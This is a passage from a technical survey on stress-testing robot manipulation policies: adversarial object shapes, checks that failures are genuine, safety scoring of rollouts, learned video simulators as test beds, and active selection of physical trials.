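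The size of the improvement is less certain. The thesis's abstract doesn't specify whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. From a starting rate of 50%, a 21% gain could mean 60.5% or 71%. "Up to" also means these are the best results. Contact-GraspNet's scores are not very stable either. Its success rates moved by about ten points when Unni Krishnan and colleagues regenerated its grasps from a different random camera viewpoint.

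Comparing against the original objects also doesn't show that the added shapes had to cause failures, because ordinary variety can help a great deal. *Function-Preserving Data Generation for Zero-Shot Real-to-Sim-to-Real Manipulation* (Xiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) kept the training set at 3,000 simulated episodes and varied the number of object shapes from 1 to 225. More shapes gave higher success on every task without any search for failures, even though each shape appeared in fewer episodes. The natural control for CrashGen would be a policy fine-tuned on the same number of randomly deformed objects.

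### Plausible shapes and likely objects

GRT's constraints keep a mesh smooth and recognisable, but they don't measure how often a robot would encounter such an object. The second prompt to GPT-4o comes closest, because it tells the model to prioritise shapes with real-world counterparts. But GPT-4o does this before the search moves the handles, and no later step checks the finished shape against real products.

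Goel and colleagues report how much more complex each shape became. At every corner of the mesh, they subtract the sum of the surrounding angles from 360°, which gives zero on a flat surface and 90° at the corner of a cube. The measure rises as these values become more varied, so it detects new bumps and creases. It doesn't detect changes in size, because enlarging a bottle leaves every angle the same, even if the bottle no longer fits in the gripper. For drawers, GPT-4o's handles increased the measure by 1.517, while a person's increased it by only 0.054 but hurt the policy's performance more.

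The deformation method that GRT borrows has a second stage, in which an image-generating network adjusts the mesh to look more natural. Goel and colleagues left this stage out after it distorted the USB plug's metal connector, even though anchor points were supposed to hold the connector in place.

Small errors of this kind matter most where parts have to fit together. Xiang and colleagues found that stretching a gear can change the size of its central hole, so it still looks like a gear but no longer fits its shaft. They mark the surfaces that must fit and deform only the rest of the object. On three tasks that depend on fit, policies trained on the resulting shapes succeeded more than 80% of the time in simulation, compared with at most 65% for policies trained on stretched shapes or on similar 3D models found online.

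Harmful changes to an object's shape can also be subtler when they only need to make one grasp fail. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *AdvGrasp* that an earlier search for objects that are hard to grasp from any angle often produced conspicuous, unrealistic deformations. AdvGrasp instead targets one grasp chosen in advance, and shifts the object's weight or tilts the surfaces under the fingers while penalising roughness. However, the robot cannot choose a different grasp for the new shape. GRT allows this, so the failures it finds are more informative about the policy.

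A search could stay closer to real objects by drawing shapes from a network trained on them. *Learning Robust Real-World Dexterous Grasping Policies via Implicit Shape Augmentation* (2022) used such a network to create varied training objects that kept the structure of the originals. The shapes would be realistic, but the search still wouldn't measure how often each one occurs, which is needed to estimate an average failure rate from worst cases.

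Those frequencies are easiest to obtain in a factory, where the manufacturer knows how much the plugs vary. A tester there could set GRT's limit on handle movement to match the manufacturing tolerance, so that any failure would involve a plug that might arrive on the line. A household robot will encounter bottles from hundreds of manufacturers, so its tester would first need to survey the bottles people own.

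## Checking that a failure belongs to the policy

Goel and colleagues had proof that a robot could insert their deformed USB plugs, because the fine-tuned policies did it. Most searches return scenes without such proof. Two objects may overlap at the start, the target may be out of the arm's reach, or the success test may reject a task that anyone watching would call finished. The tester has to rule out these failures first, because they are not evidence of a flaw in the policy.

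### Unstable starts

If a search places two objects so that they overlap, the simulator forces them apart, sometimes hard enough to throw one across the table. The task may then fail whatever the policy does. An optimiser that maximises failures will tend to return to such scenes because they reliably produce failures.

In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked for unstable starts while collecting failures of a π0.5 policy on ten tasks from LIBERO-X, a benchmark with five levels of difficulty. They excluded 2,559 of 11,190 rollouts (23%) because their starts failed a two-second hold-still check. Nearly all of these came from the seven tasks set in a study room, where almost one start in three was unstable. The three kitchen tasks lost only a handful of their more than 3,000 rollouts.

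To measure the policy's ordinary success rate, the researchers drew 500 more starts, ten for each task at each level. They rejected a start if objects overlapped by more than 2 mm, if an object flew out of place, or if the simulator's physics monitor raised an alarm before the policy took over. They set this rule before running any policy from these starts. Of the 500 starts, 437 passed, and the policy completed the task from 192 of those (43.9%).

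A further check replayed each valid start and kept the robot idle for 20 more steps. It flagged another 51 starts as unstable, and neither the original policy nor any of the eight variants tested had succeeded from any of them. The table shows how much handling these starts differently can change the success rate.

| Treatment of the doubtful starts | Successes | Starts counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
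| Count all 63 invalid starts as failures | 192 | 500 | 38.4% |
| Leave out the 63 | 192 | 437 | 43.9% |
| Leave out the 63 and the further 51 | 192 | 386 | 49.7% |
| Count all 63 as successes | 255 | 500 | 51.0% |

Invalid starts distort a list of failures even more. If all 63 had ended in failure, a tester who skipped both checks would have recorded 308 failures, 114 of them (37%) from unsound starts.

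Fixing the rule in advance prevents a subtler bias. Suppose the policy succeeded from 20 of the 63 invalid starts, and the tester checked for faulty physics only after a failure. The tester would remove the 43 failures but keep the 20 successes, giving a rate of 212 in 457, or 46.4%.

### Success tests that reject finished tasks

Li and colleagues also found 166 failures in which the robot met every condition except centring the object to within 3 cm. All came from one task, moving a mug onto a plate, and they made up about 41% of that task's failures, and 70% at the easiest level. A search on that task would mostly have found mugs standing slightly off-centre.

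The time limit had a larger effect than the invalid starts. The 43.9% success rate is for a limit of 1,200 steps, which the researchers adopted for these starts after seeing results for several versions of the policy. Under the limit they had set in advance, 1.1 times the average length of a demonstration, the same policy succeeded from 33.6% of the valid starts.

### Reach and wording

A task can be impossible even when the scene is stable. To check whether the arm can reach an object, a tester can use inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper in a given position. If no set of angles puts the gripper around the bowl without a collision, the robot can't grasp the bowl there. Passing this check suggests the task is possible but doesn't prove it, because the arm may be able to reach both the bowl and the plate but have no clear path between them.

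The instruction also has to still match the scene, which is why Zhao and colleagues repair theirs. Whether an instruction makes sense can be a matter of opinion. In *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged whether 87 instructions were feasible, infeasible or hazardous in a simulated kitchen. A human reviewer who didn't know the model's answers agreed on 74. Most of the 13 disagreements were about instructions to put something "in" an object that isn't a container. Automated checks therefore need a human audit, and LIBERO-MAX's was unfinished.

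### Running an expert from the same start

The most direct way to prove that a scene is solvable is to have another controller complete the task from the same state. *WasserMan* (Belov, Erkhov and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison in a simulated benchmark for underwater robots. The policy receives images from a wrist camera and readings of the robot's own state. The expert, a scripted controller, also receives information hidden from the policy, such as the state of the objects.

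For each change to the scene, the researchers used 30 starts with matched robot poses and water conditions. They ran three separately trained copies of the policy and the unchanged expert from every start.

| Change | Policy before | Policy after | Expert after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatch moved 4 cm one way | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Hatch moved 4 cm the other way | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
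| Hatch turned by −5° | 90 of 90 | 78 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Hatch turned by +5° | 90 of 90 | 12 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| Hatch task, delayed motors | 90 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 16 of 30 |
| Valve task, arm 20% lighter | 75 of 90 | 53 of 90 | 21 of 30 |

The moved hatch is the clearest case, because the policy failed every time in scenes that the expert always solved. All the training demonstrations had the hatch in one place, so the failure resembles those in LIBERO-PRO, where policies reached towards remembered positions. To pass, the robot has to open the hatch by at least 80°. No attempt reached 34° when the hatch was moved one way, so the evidence is a little stronger for that direction than for the other, where attempts stayed below 79° and some may have come close to passing.

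An expert's success shows that a start is solvable, but its failure doesn't show that the start is unsolvable. With delayed motors, the expert failed from 14 starts that all three copies of the policy solved. Keeping only the starts that the expert could solve would have discarded all 14. On the valve task, both controllers did worse with the lighter arm (the expert had completed 28 of 30 before the change), so some of the policy's extra failures may have come from the task becoming harder.

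Accepting a success from any source, including a person or another policy, makes more sense than Zhao and colleagues' exclusion rule, which accepts only successes by the policy under test.

In Li and colleagues' study, a human operator took over the robot at moments around the onset of each failure and completed the task in 88.8% of attempts. For 240 of the 245 failures released for training, the operator produced ten accepted recoveries. Each recovery continued a rollout that the policy had begun, so it also proves that the original scene was solvable.

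On one task, the robot had to move cookies from a drawer to a wine rack and close the drawer. The policy failed in all 120 rollouts at the two hardest levels. The operator ran out of time in two attempts from one failure state, and the researchers then stopped collecting data for those levels. Nobody has shown that this version of the task is possible, yet up to 20 of the 437 valid starts come from it.

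An expert that is given every object's position could complete the task in the dark, so its success doesn't show that the camera images contain enough information. If the search changes the lighting or the camera, a fairer reference is a person who steers the robot using only the images the policy receives.

The fault can also lie in the low-level controller that turns the policy's commands into motor forces. Belov and colleagues switched off this controller's integral term, which corrects errors that persist over time. The same policy then completed the hatch task in 0 of 90 rollouts, down from 90 of 90. Yet in the first 20 seconds, the gripper held the hatch 29% of the time in the failed rollouts, compared with 4% in the successful ones, and the hatch opened further. A search that scored early contact or progress would have rated the failed rollouts higher.

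### What failed episodes look like

Recordings of failed rollouts can show what the robot did wrong. The failures described below come from ordinary benchmark starts and systematically generated instructions, not from adversarial searches, so they show mistakes that policies can make but not how often a search would find them. *WasserMan* and *FailPoint-X* also chose their starts without a search, so their results don't show what share of the failures found by a search would pass their checks. That share could well be lower than for ordinary starts, because searches push scenes towards extremes.

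In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 failure scenarios from six policies on LIBERO tasks, without disturbing the scenes or injecting faults. In one recording, the robot misses a black bowl, then carries its empty gripper to the plate as if it were holding the bowl. In another, the robot is told to open a drawer but makes a placing motion near a plate. They conclude that policies don't reliably check whether an action has worked. They present the two recordings as illustrations and don't report how often such failures occur.

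They also restarted policies from failure states to test whether the policies could still finish the task. On the LIBERO-Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 56.9% of trials when it only had to retry the failed action, and in 30.8% when it had to adapt its movement to a displaced object. Success fell to 8.9% when it first had to restore an object to a usable state, and to 3.9% when it first had to fix something else in the scene.

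Some of those restarts may have been unsolvable. Human operators recorded recoveries in 413 scenarios, but Liu and colleagues left those scenarios out of the scored set. The scored trials also shift loose objects by up to 2 cm, and half of the trials begin with the gripper closed. Even a successful recovery from the recorded state wouldn't prove that the altered state was solvable.

Darwish and colleagues tested OpenVLA on new instructions. They combined actions and objects from LIBERO into 87 instructions, with every pairing appearing at least once, and left all the objects in place. OpenVLA performed or visibly attempted one of its training tasks in 43 of the 87 episodes. For instance, when the instruction mentioned the plate, the robot tended to reach for the bowl, as it had when trained to put the bowl on the plate.

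No policy followed any of the 87 instructions, but the language model had judged 62 of them infeasible, and for those a robot that safely does nothing is behaving correctly. The failures on the 24 instructions labelled feasible are more serious. OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and π0.5 completed none of them, even though each had succeeded on all ten original tasks. However, the feasibility labels came from judgement rather than from a controller that had completed the tasks.

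### Failing a task and doing harm

In 13 of the 87 episodes, OpenVLA also created a hazard that the instruction hadn't asked for. It tipped over a wine bottle in three of them. In others it dropped a bowl from a height, or turned on the stove and left it unattended when told to "put the rack in the stove". A pass-or-fail score gives these episodes the same zero as the 12 in which the robot froze or did nothing. Nine of the hazards followed infeasible instructions, for which not completing the task was the right outcome.

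The score also leaves out harm in rollouts that succeed. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies eight safety rules to ordinary benchmark rollouts. A rollout counts as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, the robot moves a bystander object by more than 5 mm, or it tilts a carried object by more than 15°. *SafeVLA-Bench* drops rules that conflict with the task, such as the tilt limit when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

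Fifteen policies each succeeded in more than 90% of their LIBERO rollouts, but 18% to 28% of each policy's rollouts were unsafe, meaning they broke a rule. π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of its rollouts and was unsafe in 22.4%. Since it failed in only 3.4%, at least 19% of its rollouts were both successful and unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, a kitchen benchmark, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful rollouts were unsafe.

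Nudging a salt shaker by 6 mm and slamming it into the wall count equally as "unsafe", so Fan and colleagues also score severity. For contact force, the severity is the excess over 200 newtons divided by 200, capped at 1, so 201 newtons scores 0.005 and 500 newtons scores 1. The limits are stand-ins for use in a simulator, and meeting them doesn't certify that a physical robot is safe.

A crash test could use such a severity score as a second target and search separately for scenes where the robot does damage. It would still need the stability check, because a simulator that forces overlapping objects apart can produce large contact forces before the robot has moved.

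## Tests in learned simulators and on physical robots

A hand-built simulator needs a model of every object in the scene, and a policy that fails in simulation may do better or worse on a real robot. In Goel and colleagues' tests with printed plugs, failures occurred about as often as their simulator had predicted. Zhao and colleagues' physical trials tested repaired policies but did not test the scenes that the search had found. Testers can avoid the hand-built simulator by starting from real camera images and using an image or video model to show what would change. They can also test the physical robot directly, but they can run only a few trials and have to choose them well.

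### Predicting failures from edited images

It is hard to guess which changes will hurt a policy. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind and Princeton, describe a grasping policy whose success rate fell from about 65% to 10% when the table height changed by a few centimetres. A person standing close to the table made almost no difference. Their method, RoboART, tries to predict such results without running the robot in the changed scene:

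1. The tester collects camera images from the start of ordinary attempts.
2. An image-editing model alters each image according to a written instruction, such as adding a person or turning the light blue. It makes four versions, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all.
3. The policy processes each edited image, and the program measures how far the resulting activations are from those for the most similar training images.
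4. An image counts as anomalous if that distance exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images that are not anomalous.

The program sets the threshold so that the share of ordinary images it labels anomalies matches the policy's ordinary failure rate. Suppose the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time and the tester has 100 ordinary images. The threshold is then the 66th smallest distance, which leaves 34 anomalies. If 80 of 100 images edited to add blue light exceed that distance, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%.

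Like VLAMotor, the method assumes that a policy fails more often in scenes unlike its training data, but RoboART's score measures that distance directly.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions for two policies and twelve changes: three light colours, three table colours, four added objects, a person, and a different table height. They ran more than 500 physical trials, at least 20 for each policy and change. For the two policies, the predicted and measured rankings of the changes correlated at 0.8 and 0.7, and the predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points.

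The paper describes even the 19-point error as roughly what chance would produce with so few trials. That seems generous, because with 20 trials chance moves a measured success rate by at most about nine points on average. This could explain most of the first error but not most of the 19-point one.

Majumdar and colleagues also replaced the edited images with real ones from the changed scenes, and the average errors were 20 and 21 points. For the first policy, this was about twice the 10-point error with edited images. The researchers had only about 20 real images per change, compared with 100 edited ones. This probably explains part of the difference, but the 10-point result may also have been a little lucky.

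RoboART can't detect changes that the first image doesn't show, such as a heavier object. The editing model also doesn't adjust shadows when it changes the lighting, and it edits the overhead and wrist images separately, so a new object may look different in each. The tester chooses the list of changes by hand. Majumdar and colleagues suggest expanding that list around the worst predictions, which would turn the method into a search.

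They also collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions. Fine-tuning on them raised the success rate two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under other light and table colours. The comparison was with the original policy, so it doesn't show whether demonstrations in other conditions would have helped as much.

### Rollouts inside a video model

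RoboART covers only the start of a rollout. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) generated the rest. The Google DeepMind team fine-tuned Veo 2, a video-generating model, on recordings of robots. From the current images from four cameras and the arm positions the policy has commanded, the model generates the images that should follow. The policy uses those images to choose its next actions, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

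The team compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran more than 1,600 physical trials over the whole study. The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. A developer could therefore use it to choose between versions but not to estimate how often one will fail.

The study measures ranking errors by finding, for each policy, the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy that the model ranked on the wrong side of it, then averaging these gaps over all policies. Suppose two of eight policies have real success rates of 70% and 60%, and the model swaps them but ranks every other pair correctly. Those two policies each have a gap of 10 percentage points and the other six have a gap of zero, so the score is 20/8 = 2.5 points, or 0.025.

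An image editor alters the overhead view of a scene, and another version of Veo generates the views from the other three cameras, which reduces the mismatch between views that RoboART had. The team then rebuilt the altered scenes on a real table. For the team's strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that added soft toys would lower the success rate least, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar target object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but with only four kinds of change, a positive correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in fourteen.

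The videos also showed how the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot went for a familiar banana instead.

The team used the same method to look for unsafe behaviour. A language model screened the scenarios and kept those with a hazard that could be recognised only from the image and the instruction together. In one video, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The robot did the same things when the team recreated these scenes with real props. The team presents these as examples and does not say how many predicted behaviours failed to recur. They also report that contact with small objects is still difficult to generate, and that an object sometimes appears from nowhere.

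### Whether generated failures match the real ones

Besides ranking policies correctly, a simulator used for crash tests has to show the generated robot failing in the same scenes as the real one, and preferably in the same way. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested this on seven world models other than Veo. These models are networks that predict what the cameras will show after the robot acts.

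The researchers ran each policy from matching starts in a conventional simulator and in each world model. Two experts labelled every failure by type (choosing the wrong object or order of steps, or carrying out a step badly) and by the stage of the task where it happened. The researchers also ran the conventional simulator a second time to measure ordinary variation. The table gives the results on RoboTwin.

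| Comparison | Seven world models | Simulator run again |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the frequency of each failure type | 15.9–33.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Correlation between policies' success rates | −0.31 to 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Correlation between policies' failure rates at each stage | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Correct direction when an object moves | 49–69% | 100% |
| Correct direction when an object turns | 26–59% | 95% |
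| Correct direction when an object changes size | 29–76% | 100% |

In a block-sorting task, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of the simulator's rollouts and while placing it in 16%. In rollouts from the world model DreamDojo, those rates were 6% and 46%. A developer who trusted DreamDojo would have tried to fix placing instead of grasping.

The last three rows of the table are the most relevant to crash-testing. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of neighbouring scenes whose success rates differed by at least 30 points, selected 60, and measured each scene again with fresh random seeds to avoid counting lucky or unlucky scenes as discoveries. The world models underestimated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20° reduced success from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and the other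 two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

The models did worse still on LIBERO, where they got the direction right at most 17.5% of the time. Some models predicted no successes in either scene, which is a tie and counts as wrong. When objects moved, two models got none of the directions right, and both had an average error of 52.8 points, the same as if they had always predicted no change.

All these comparisons use a conventional simulator as the standard. Zhang and colleagues also collected 400 rollouts on a physical G1 humanoid, which swept up rubbish and collected clothes. The average errors in failure types were smaller, at 9 to 24 points, but without a repeat run it is unclear how much of that was chance. The team did not test neighbouring scenes on the physical robot.

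These results seem to conflict with *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, but both can be right. That paper reports a correlation of 0.989 between eight policies' results in a video model and their results on a real-world leaderboard. An overall score averages many tasks, so errors in particular scenes can cancel out. Policies of very different ability are also easy to rank. A search for failures, however, needs the video model to be accurate in particular scenes.

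### Models that imagine success

Veo's success rates were too low, but other world models often show a success where the robot failed. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), the robot failed to lift a milk carton in the original recording but lifted it cleanly in the generated video. The paper attributes this error to training data that consist mostly of successful attempts.

*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) measured this bias in Cosmos Policy, which predicts both a video of an attempt and a value for how well it will go. On 231 failures kept out of training, the value was too optimistic in 71.4% of cases and the video showed a false success in 58.0%. A repaired version reduced these figures to 28.1% and 45.0%. Further training also helped in *DreamTrue* (2026), where the average error in predicted success rates fell from 12.9 to 7.1 points. *ProWorld* (2026) uses simulated failures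 in training to reduce the same bias.

*StressDream* (2026) instead steers the generated video towards a failure described in words, while keeping the robot's actions the same. This can reveal failures that ordinary generation misses, but the resulting video shows only that the failure is plausible under the model, not how likely it is.

A search in a learned simulator will miss failures if the simulator overestimates how often the policy succeeds, and will return many false ones if it underestimates this. Physical trials can expose the false failures, but they won't reveal the missed ones unless the tester also tries some scenes that the simulator predicts are safe.

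### Choosing the next physical trial

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, studied how to choose physical trials to describe a policy's performance across the full range of test conditions. They fine-tuned π0 for three tasks on a UR5e arm: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid and used three table heights and three camera positions.

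They first ran every valid combination once, for a total of 2,331 trials at about a minute each, or nearly 39 hours. They could then replay the choice of trials on a computer, looking up each result instead of running the robot. The replay starts with 30 random trials and repeats the following step until it reaches 100:

1. Fit a surrogate model to the results so far.
2. Calculate how much a trial of each untested scene would teach.
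3. Run the most informative one.
4. Add the result and fit the surrogate again.

One of their surrogates is a Gaussian process, which predicts a score for each scene and an uncertainty for that prediction. Suppose a bowl can start anywhere along a 40 cm line. The policy has succeeded with the bowl at 0 cm (a score of 1) and failed at 20 cm (a score of 0). The model assumes that scores at two positions d apart have a correlation of exp(−(d/ℓ)²), with ℓ = 10 cm here. Before any trials, it predicts 0.5 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After the two trials, it predicts:

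| Bowl position | Predicted score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 24 cm | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 40 cm | 0.49 | 0.50 |

To describe performance along the whole line, a tester should try 40 cm, where the model's predictions are least certain, but 24 cm is the better choice for finding another failure because the predicted score is lowest there.

If the trial at 40 cm succeeds, the refitted model's prediction at 30 cm rises from 0.31 to 0.50. Uncertainty is then greatest at 10 and 30 cm, halfway between tested positions, so the next trial is at one of those positions. The tester who saw a failure at 24 cm would probably run the next trial near 24 cm.

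The squared uncertainty at a position is 0.25 × (1 − cᵀC⁻¹c), where c holds the position's correlations with the tested positions and C holds the correlations among the tested positions. The formula doesn't include the scores, so as long as ℓ stays fixed, a tester who always picks the most uncertain scene will run the same trials whether the robot succeeds or fails. In practice, refitting also updates ℓ, separately for each factor, so the results have some influence on which scenes the tester picks.

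Liao and colleagues got their best results with a different surrogate, a group of four neural networks, and a different rule, which picks the scene where the networks' predictions differ most. For a pass-or-fail result, the rule subtracts the networks' average uncertainty from the uncertainty of their combined prediction. If two networks predict a 10% chance of success and two predict 90%, the combined prediction is 50%, with an uncertainty of 1 bit. Each network's own uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the trial scores 0.53. If all four predict 50%, the trial scores zero, because every network models the result as a coin toss and another trial would do little to improve their predictions.

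### How many trials this saves

Usually, 60 to 80 chosen trials predicted scores as accurately as 100 random trials did. On a measure that also accounts for how realistic the uncertainty is, 35 to 50 chosen trials matched 100 random ones.

Some of the saving may come from the surrogate rather than the choice of trials, because the random baseline always used a Gaussian process while the best active method used neural networks. The replay also has only one result for each scene. Liao and colleagues treat the policy's randomness as negligible because the policy behaved consistently in repeated trials, but they also suggest randomness as one reason the prediction error never reached zero.

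Running fewer trials may not shorten testing by as much, because moving a camera or changing the table height takes longer than moving a block. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, account for this when they choose which policy and task to test next. They divide the information they expect from a trial by λ × (switching cost) + 1, where λ sets the weight on switching. With λ = 1, a trial of the current task that is expected to yield 0.2 bits scores 0.2, because it has no switching cost. A trial of another task that is expected to yield 0.5 bits, with a switching cost of 4, scores only 0.1, so the tester stays with the current task.

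Anwar and colleagues replayed recorded evaluations, including those of OpenVLA. Choosing tests by how informative they were expected to be gave better estimates of average performance for the same effort, but was only marginally better than random choice at predicting the full range of outcomes. They add that finding the worst tasks would need a different strategy.

Liao and colleagues made the same distinction when they rejected a rule that favours scenes with large losses, partly because it would leave the rest of the space poorly covered. An and colleagues' maps of blind spots had the same problem when the search concentrated on the cells that looked worst.

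The scenes where a policy performs worst are not always the most useful places to collect new demonstrations. Liao and colleagues collected them either in scenes where they had seen the policy fail or in scenes where the surrogate confidently predicted failure. On the cup task, the policy initially scored lower in the predicted-failure scenes than in the observed-failure scenes (0.23 against 0.50, out of 3). Yet training on demonstrations from the predicted-failure scenes raised the average score over all scenes by only 0.45, compared with 0.61 for the observed-failure scenes.

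### Guiding physical trials with a cheaper system

A tester who wants failures can use a simulator to decide which physical trials to run. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, combine a cheap system, such as a simulator, with an expensive target system. They fit a surrogate to the target's results and adjust its predictions using the cheap system:

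estimated risk = (average surrogate risk) + β × (average risk in extra cheap tests − average risk in paired cheap tests)

All three averages cover scenes close to the candidate. The paired tests use the same scenes as the surrogate's predictions, and β is larger when the two systems' results vary together. Suppose the surrogate predicts an average risk of 0.40 for five nearby scenes, and the simulator gives an average of 0.30 for the same five and 0.50 for 20 others. With β = 0.8, the estimate is 0.40 + 0.8 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.56. If the threshold for a likely failure is 0.50, the tester would have skipped the candidate at 0.40 but has reason to try it at 0.56.

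The adjustment makes the estimate less noisy, but it can't correct a surrogate that is wrong on average, because the formula uses the surrogate's predictions instead of new target results.

To choose a batch, the method first keeps the candidates that would add most to the range of tested scenes, then drops those with an estimated risk below the threshold. It divides the rest into groups, tests one scene from each, and refits the surrogate. Parashar and colleagues also tried leaving parts of this out, in a test of how well a vision system detected vehicles in driving images:

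| Rule for choosing tests | Tests that found a failure | Variety of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scenes only | 11% | 0.91 |
| Full method | 24% | 0.78 |
| Estimated risk only | 32% | 0.48 |

Choosing by risk alone found almost three times as many failures as choosing by range alone, but its failures were much more alike. The full method's figure fell from 24% to 14% when the simulator's information was removed and the number of predictions was kept the same. The simulator was less useful in a test of driving plans, where its results correlated at only about 0.15 with the surrogate's predictions in the failing regions. Removing the simulator from that test slightly increased the number of failures found.

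The only physical robot in the study is a four-legged Unitree Go2, which had to walk at a commanded speed and turning rate. Each search used 2,000 simulated trials and 30 physical ones, of which ten were random and 20 were chosen in batches of five. The study's method produced failures in about 60% of the physical trials and severe failures in about 20%. A competing method produced failures in 50%, none of them severe. The researchers repeated the comparison only twice.

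The walking controller may not have caused some of those failures. The researchers had fenced the test area with cardboard boxes, and at high commanded speeds the robot reached a box and its obstacle avoidance stopped it. No controller could have followed the command without walking through the boxes, so these scenes may fail the solvability test, just as a scene does when an object is out of the arm's reach.

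Parashar and colleagues also tested a manipulation policy, RT-1-X, on picking up a drink can, with 19 scene parameters and 70 target tests. Both the target and its easier-to-test proxy were simulators, with extra visual noise in the target, so the study doesn't show whether the method finds more failures on a physical arm. A video model could in principle replace the simulator as the proxy, but it would help only if its results correlated with the robot's across scenes, and the models in *WorldFailBench* did badly on this.
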